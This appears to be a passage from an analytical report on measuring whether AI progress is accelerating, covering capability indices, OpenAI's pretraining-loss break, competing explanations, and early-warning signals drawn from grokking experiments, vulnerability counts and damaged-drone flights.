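The uneven time-horizon scale that Nguyen and Fithian describe could also distort the slope. A steady gain in ability would look like fast growth while models crossed the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, and slower growth after that. Yet time horizons kept growing quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so this unevenness probably doesn't explain the later speed-up. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time. Only METR has the data to test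 this.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic maintains its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, called AECI, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of the ECI. The two indices could therefore show breaks at different times.

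Anthropic's slope test shows how much a single model can affect an estimated slope. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend fitted to eight models, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it. If a researcher estimates the new slope from five models released two months apart, a last model 5.8 points above the trend raises the estimate by 7 points a year, while one 1.0 point above raises it by only 1.2 points a year.

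METR later examined the index with access to internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

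Critics asked whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

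A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different models and break dates:

| Version of the fit | Slope after the break |
|---|---|
| METR's fit | 1.9 times the earlier slope, about 29 points a year |
| Jump at Claude Mythos Preview, without the smaller Sonnet models | 1.63 times the earlier slope |
| Same, but with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times the earlier slope |
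| Without the Mythos models | 34.8 points a year |

These informal refits all show progress speeding up, but by different amounts. dprkay notes that the error bars are large enough for the apparent break to be noise, but their best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the earlier pace.

This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. A factor of 2 lies well inside METR's confidence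 interval, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar delay. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this judgment on 5 November, almost four months later.

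### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

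Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At a loss of 0.70, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 50%. Another year at the old pace would raise it to 51%, and a year at the new pace to 58%.

The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the acceleration itself, because the earlier slope is close to zero. If the later slope is 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

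GPT-4.5, a larger model, also fits the two lines badly. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it is about as good as the much later GPT-5.5, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI had therefore already reached a lower loss but did not continue from there, so the slow decline up to 2026 partly reflects which models it chose to release.

Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new method produced fewer tokens, it would have raised the loss per token, hiding some of the progress made before 2026 and making the first line too flat. This change could not have created a break in February 2026, because it happened much earlier.

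Don't Worry About the Vase also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. The blog describes this as doubtful but possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. The sample is also all code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code, without a similar gain elsewhere. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the things developers still adjust.

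Plotting models by release date can also distort the slope. If the time between pretraining and release shrank from nine months to three over the course of a year, that year's releases would cover 18 months of progress, and the slope would look 50% steeper even if research had not sped up. This effect is too small to explain a sevenfold change, but it could matter for the smaller breaks in capability indices.

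### Breaks that appear in one series and not in another

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR's assessment is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

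According to METR, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update, shows a break in early 2026, although a large improvement in base models would be expected to raise benchmark scores too. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Improvements in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

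If so, one source of progress may have replaced another. Suppose better base models added 2 points a year to an index and better use of output tokens added 12. If these contributions changed to 10 and 4, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, but the loss would fall much faster. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

The lack of a break in the ECI is some evidence against a sudden doubling of the industry's pace in early 2026. Under the assumptions used for the table of detection times, an increase from 14 to 28 points a year would have an 80% chance of being detected within five months if scores scatter by 2 points, and within eight months if they scatter by 4. A smaller increase could still have gone undetected.

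### The dispute over causes

METR attributes most of Anthropic's present acceleration to AI. EconoTimes reports an estimate of about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, but it found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's evidence was not decisive, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher METR quoted favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic removed the factor's name from the published version.

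Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. If better software normally accounts for half of progress and growing compute for the rest, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software accounts for two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra takes software progress to be two to three times as fast, which would require AI to speed up researchers four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls at Anthropic,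 staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these estimates little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long.

This calculation is mainly useful for testing the explanation. If careful measurements showed that AI made researchers only three times as fast, the model would predict overall progress at about 1.4 to 1.5 times the old pace. AI-assisted research would then explain only part of a doubling.

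*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the break in OpenAI's series that does not require AI to have sped up research. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and put two years of accumulated research into one model. That model, known internally as Spud, appeared around March 2026, close to the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it in similar terms. By then the company had far more compute than its earlier runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

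nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a different argument about Anthropic. The trend break of 2024 in the overall ECI came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not improving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

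The frontier, meaning the series of best scores across all companies, can steepen even when no company has sped up. Suppose that one company improves by 6 points a year and another, which starts from behind, by 14. When the second overtakes the first, the slope of the frontier changes from 6 to 14. If every company improves at a constant rate, any change in the frontier's slope is an increase. Researchers therefore need to look at each company separately before they search for the cause of a change in slope.

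Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these views. He thinks part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example when reinforcement learning opened up a new way to improve models, rather than from more research effort. Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor.

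### What could settle it

These explanations can all be partly true, since the breaks occurred at different times and in different companies. But they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Loss and benchmark scores both keep improving at the faster pace, or speed up further | How much faster researchers work with AI |
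| Delayed fixes released together | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the accumulated improvements are used up | The loss of several more base models |
| Larger training runs | Loss follows the same curve as before when plotted against compute | The training compute of each model |
| Each company adopts reinforcement learning once | Each company's benchmark slope changes once, with little effect on loss | A separate series for each company |

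If delayed fixes caused OpenAI's break, its average pace over the whole period is a better guide to the future than its pace since February. METR's two slopes imply an average fall of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent pace. Six months from now, forecasts based on the two rates would be about 0.055 apart, so a few more models might distinguish them. A return to the slower pace would be evidence against a self-reinforcing, AI-driven acceleration, but it would not show whether delayed fixes or a burst of larger runs caused the break.

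To test for larger training runs, researchers would need the graph Raschka asks for, with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published such a graph.

According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning hardly changes the loss. If Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, then the late arrival of reinforcement learning can't fully explain Anthropic's progress. It could still explain the benchmark gains of late 2025, which METR also attributes partly to factors other than AI.

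Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not end the dispute.

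## Denser sources of data: training runs, event counts and deliberate tests

Companies set a new capability record only every few weeks, but related data are often much denser. Developers can log a training run's loss at every step, public databases record new software vulnerabilities every day, and engineers can measure a machine's motion hundreds of times a second. These records are long enough to test for early warnings. But each describes a training run, a stream of discoveries, a market or a device, so a warning from one may not apply to the next generation of AI models.

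### Sudden learning within a training run

Neural networks sometimes memorise their training examples quickly but learn the underlying rule much later and suddenly, which researchers call grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained ten small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The networks memorised their training data, a fifth of all possible pairs, after about 500 steps. They stayed near chance on unseen pairs for thousands more steps, and took 14,360 steps on average to get 99% of those pairs right.

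If such a network recovers from a disturbance in about 100 steps, as in the earlier optimizer example, the wait before grokking lasts well over 100 relaxation times. That would be enough to estimate a steady return rate to within about 12%. But the main precursor studies of 2026 base their alarms on other quantities inside the network, not on slower recovery.

Truong and colleagues track how evenly a network's internal activity is spread. If p₁ to p_d are the shares of the variation that fall along d independent directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

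H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d.

The measure is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when only one varies. In these runs it started at about 0.78 and had fallen to about 0.61 when the network generalised. A sharp drop preceded grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps, or 7% of the time to grokking.

Truong and colleagues also forecast the time remaining before grokking, which was roughly proportional to (H − 0.609)^1.65. The forecasts were rough, with a 95% interval of about 6,000 steps either way. On held-out runs, the average error was only 3.2% at the last check before grokking, but by then grokking was so close that predicting it immediately would have been almost exactly right. On a second task, the method detected the drop in advance in only five of ten runs. In a simpler type of network, the entropy collapsed but the network never generalised, which would be a false alarm.

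The exponent in the paper's formula means that when the gap to the threshold halves, the remaining time falls to about a third, so the entropy drops faster and faster as grokking approaches. This differs from critical slowing down, to which the paper likens its formula. The entropy also doesn't measure how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of training steps matters. The method trains a network on one batch of examples and then another, repeats this from the same starting point with the batches in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights. A large difference indicates that the loss landscape is strongly curved. The method gives a warning when the difference, scaled by the size of the steps, exceeds both ten times its initial value and a fixed minimum.

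Xu used two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Of 29 runs, 27 grokked, and Xu's run-by-run figures show that the alarm came before grokking in 26 of them. The lead time ranged from 17% to 98% of the time to grokking.

But an alarm that comes early in every run is little help in predicting when grokking will happen. In three bracket runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 each time, while grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

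Xu reports no false positives because none of six control runs grokked. But a false positive would be a rise in the measure in a run that never groks, and the controls could still have shown one. In Xu's earlier experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in control runs that didn't grok, so the tenfold threshold alone might well produce false positives. The evidence that curvature plays a causal role is stronger. Mild disturbances that increased it brought grokking forward by 32% to 40%, and suppressing it delayed or prevented grokking.

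### A forecast with a known precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set a stricter test using induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B after the next A. Induction depends on a simpler circuit that forms first, an attention head that attends to the preceding token.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the time to emergence. Runs in which it formed sooner also acquired induction sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' warning.

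Howe then published the forecasting rule before training new models to test it. The rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the delay by more than a factor of two, but the alarm still came about 84% of the way to emergence. A rule based on that proportion held in all five runs of a further test.

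To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. These models produced no false alarms at first. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful in itself, and the precursor formed in all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the precursor eliminated these false alarms. The combined rule raised none in 33 such runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

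| Study | What it tracks | Runs | Warning, as a share of the time to the event | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Spread of internal activity | 10 | 7% on average | Entropy also collapsed in networks that never grokked |
| Xu | Effect of the order of training steps | 29 | 17% to 98% | Not established |
| Howe | A circuit that induction depends on | 30, then 25 in tests of fixed rules | About 15% | 10 of 10 for the circuit alone in the hardest test, 0 of 33 for the combined rule |

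Howe's work on grokking is a reason for caution about general-purpose measures. One such measure, which needed no labelled data, raised false alarms in a pre-registered test after earlier appearing to give 34,200 steps of warning. It had mainly been detecting Howe's interventions in training. Howe's successful forecast required knowing in advance which circuit to look for.

If the 84% rule held in a frontier run and an ability emerged on day 50, the alarm would come on day 42, in time to pause the run. But Howe has not shown that the method works on frontier models. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers also train each frontier model only once, so they have no comparable runs in which to measure the alarm's timing or count false alarms.

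A precursor might also warn about the next model. If a finished model has the precursor but not the ability, a successor with more training may acquire both. Howe found this intermediate state in an early version of the public model OLMo-2, saved after one billion tokens of training. The next version Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, had the ability.

### Escape by chance

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would give no such warning. Ersoy and Wiesner studied linear networks with 170 weights, which are simple enough for them to calculate the loss landscape. In these networks, a barrier separates a good solution from a worse one. A network placed in the worse solution stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data and then abruptly escaped.

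The noise that drives the escape comes from the random choice of training examples at each step. The average waiting time τ followed

ln τ = ln τ₀ + cB/η,

where B is the number of examples per step, η is the learning rate, and τ₀ and c are constants, with c depending on the height of the barrier. Larger batches mean less noise. If an escape takes 100τ₀ on average, doubling the batch size raises the wait to 10,000τ₀.

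This is noise-induced tipping, so the return rate need not fall beforehand. If the chance of escape is the same on every pass, a network that has gone 5,000 passes without escaping is no more likely to escape on the next one than a network that has gone 500. Variance and autocorrelation might rise during the escape, as they did in Boettiger and Hastings' simulations of chance collapses, but that would be too late for a useful warning.

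These experiments show that chance escape can look like grokking, but they don't show that grokking usually happens this way. The researchers had to put the networks in the trap, and a network that started from random weights found the good solution in about ten passes. Howe's forecasts also suggest that induction develops differently, because nobody could predict the timing of a purely random escape 975 steps ahead. Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that the term grokking covers several mechanisms. Researchers should not take reassurance from steady indicators until they know which mechanism applies to a given ability.

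### Counting discoveries

Outside training runs, some of the densest public records are counts of discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public data on cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, using January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in reported software vulnerabilities. The table includes cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, a library for encryption:

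| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Annual rate, relative to 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

Epoch AI reports a similar surge in serious vulnerabilities. In June 2026, major organisations published about 1,550 of high or critical severity, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

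Early-warning statistics would be misleading if applied to such counts. When events occur independently, the variance of their count equals its average, so a rise in the average from 500 to 1,550 a month roughly triples the variance without any loss of stability. Taking the square root of each count largely removes this effect. Reporting practices also create patterns. Microsoft, for example, releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month, and the dates show when it disclosed a flaw, not when someone found it.

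The surge also gave no warning of Claude Mythos Preview, because it came after the model. Vulnerability counts measure what people do with existing capabilities, and they depend on how much people spend looking for vulnerabilities. Attacks may be a better measure of harm, and they have grown more slowly. According to figures from the security company Vulncheck, cited by METR, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose by 45%. But exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years, so this gap may not last.

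In mathematics, METR found a probable acceleration but no reliable baseline. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the count is little guide to their value. Solutions to listed open problems are clearer events, but there are far fewer of them. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of the roughly 100 problems on a list by Ben Green, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, people and AI had solved two more and half of another. At the old rate, chance alone would produce three or more solutions in about 13% of eight-month periods. Counts also give every result equal weight, however important it is.

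As of August, METR saw no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress, including compression, matrix multiplication and the training of small neural networks. One of the best of these records tracks the chess program Stockfish. A third party runs 20,000 games between each development version and the same opponent on the same machine, so the test never changes, unlike most AI benchmarks. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, almost entirely without help from AI. METR suspects that AI companies may be making faster progress on their own algorithms without disclosing it, in which case public counts would miss the discoveries that matter most for AI progress.

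### Research topics and electric cars

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used a different kind of count to predict which AI research topics would surge. They analysed 80,814 papers from five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their signature flags a topic if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
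- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They fixed these thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. In total, 30 topics tripled, so recall was 63%. Flagged topics were about twice as likely to triple as topics overall (13.5%), but nearly three quarters of them did not.

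The definition of a surge is also less demanding than it looks. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of the field grew 2.3-fold, and one that tripled by 2025 had increased its share by only about a third. The signature measures early growth rather than slowing recovery, which would be very hard to measure with nine annual values per topic. It may help researchers choose what to read, but a surge in papers about AI agents doesn't mean that agents are about to become much more capable.

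Market data can come closer to what the theory requires. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used daily data from 2018 to 2023 to study how often visitors to a British car-selling website viewed adverts for electric cars. They found that the share of views going to electric cars jumped after particular events and then fell back, taking longer to do so as time went on. Autocorrelation and variance also rose, which fits a market approaching a tipping point towards electric cars.

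The rise in variance is the weakest part of this evidence, because a share tends to fluctuate more in absolute terms as it grows, as do time horizons measured in hours. The slower return after each jump is more convincing because it is a direct measure of recovery. Boulton and colleagues suggested in an earlier conference abstract that the market for cheap and mid-priced cars might already have tipped, around when second-hand electric cars matched the price of comparable petrol and diesel cars.

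An AI company could analyse the daily use of its products in the same way, measuring how long usage takes to settle after each release. A warning would be about adoption rather than capability, but it might still be relevant to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which society is the system that reaches a tipping point.

### Disturbing a system on purpose

Global Tipping Points, which discusses the electric-car case, distinguishes two ways to measure resilience. Researchers can follow the autocorrelation over a long period, or they can time the recovery from a known disturbance. If a disturbance moves the system a distance D from its stable state, the expected deviation after a time t is D × exp(−αt). A researcher who then measures a deviation x can estimate the return rate as

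α = ln(D/x)/t.

Suppose D is ten times the typical size of the system's random fluctuations. A single measurement one relaxation time after the disturbance gives α to within about 25%. Watching the undisturbed system fluctuate would take about 32 relaxation times to reach the same accuracy. Using four disturbances instead of one halves the error.

The researcher has to know both the normal state and the size of the disturbance, and must not push too hard. In the saddle-node model at λ = −0.25, with σ = 0.05, a push of this size towards the rim covers about a third of the distance. The system's initial recovery rate is then about a third lower than after a small push, so it looks less stable than it is.

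Such tests are feasible for parts of AI development. Engineers could slightly alter the weights during a training run and time how long the loss takes to return to its trend. A company could plant a harmless security flaw and time how long its staff take to find and fix it. To measure recovery across model generations, developers would have to plant a flaw in a model and count how many later versions still had it. Versions come about eight weeks apart, so even one such test could take months, and compute and methods would change in the meantime.

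### Drones with damaged propellers

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough engineering test of critical slowing down in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, later published in *PNAS*. They flew small quadcopters with increasing damage to one blade. The main drone always lost control at about 30% damage and sometimes at 15%. At 10% it still flew almost as well as an undamaged one, so its flight path gave no sign of the danger.

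The team analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, at 0%, 10% and 15% damage. They sampled the speed of each rotor 500 times a second and computed the autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds, or 300 observations. To compare damage levels, they took the median for each rotor in each flight:

| Damage | Typical rise in autocorrelation | Chance that a damaged flight's value exceeds an undamaged flight's |
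|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 59% |
| 15% | 0.027 | 76% |

The last column is equivalent to the AUC, so 50% is no better than guessing. The effect at 10% damage is real but far too small to give a reliable warning from one flight. Van Beers and colleagues treated a drone's four rotors as independent, although the rotors share the same wind and controller, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the statistical tests imply. But including the undamaged rotors, which hardly changed, diluted the signal.

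Only very dense data could reveal such small changes. When autocorrelation is about 0.5, an estimate from 300 observations has a standard error of 0.05, larger than either rise. A one-minute flight provides 30,000 observations, which reduces the standard error to 0.005. Collecting that many observations would take about 4,000 years at a rate of one record-setting AI model every 48 days.

The indicator also picked up problems that the team had not introduced. Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. But engineers cannot tell from a rise in autocorrelation what caused it or how far away the threshold is. They also have to judge the rise against the same drone's normal behaviour. A similar drone with different control software could still hover at 55% damage, so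 engineers would need a new baseline after changing the software. Each new AI model would also need its own baseline.

A follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, used the indicator to make forecasts and tested them on four drones and 91 real losses of control. Autocorrelation alone raised too many false alarms, so the researchers compared its recent values with those from normal flight and combined several detectors. The method warned up to 0.9 seconds ahead, which they consider enough time for a drone's controller to respond. It does not cover collisions or sudden faults, because these happen without a gradual approach to detect.

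### Many runs in place of one long record

The drone team set blade damage at fixed levels instead of waiting for a blade to wear out. They flew many times at each level, so the forcing stayed constant while they measured. AI researchers could do the same with small models, training several at each size or compute level and measuring how quickly the models recover from a standard disturbance. The speed of AI progress would not affect these measurements.

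Repeated runs also let researchers compute the variance across runs at one moment, without a rolling window. They need about 34 runs at each level to detect a doubling of the variance at two standard errors. If each run used a thousandth of a frontier run's compute, 34 runs would use about 3% of it.

Differences in timing between runs could still produce a false signal. Howe's 30 models acquired induction at different steps between 5,650 and 7,400. Variance across runs would rise during that period just because some models had the ability and others did not yet. Researchers would have to look for a rise in variance before the first model acquired induction.

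Researchers would also have to choose the right forcing. Howe examined five public Pythia models in three sizes, and all acquired induction after about 2.1 billion training tokens. A researcher who compared the finished models by size would have missed the threshold, because all five had already passed it.

Even with the right forcing, a trend across small models helps forecasting only if larger models behave the same way. Developers could test this by publishing a prediction, based on the smaller models, of when a larger model will acquire an ability before training it.
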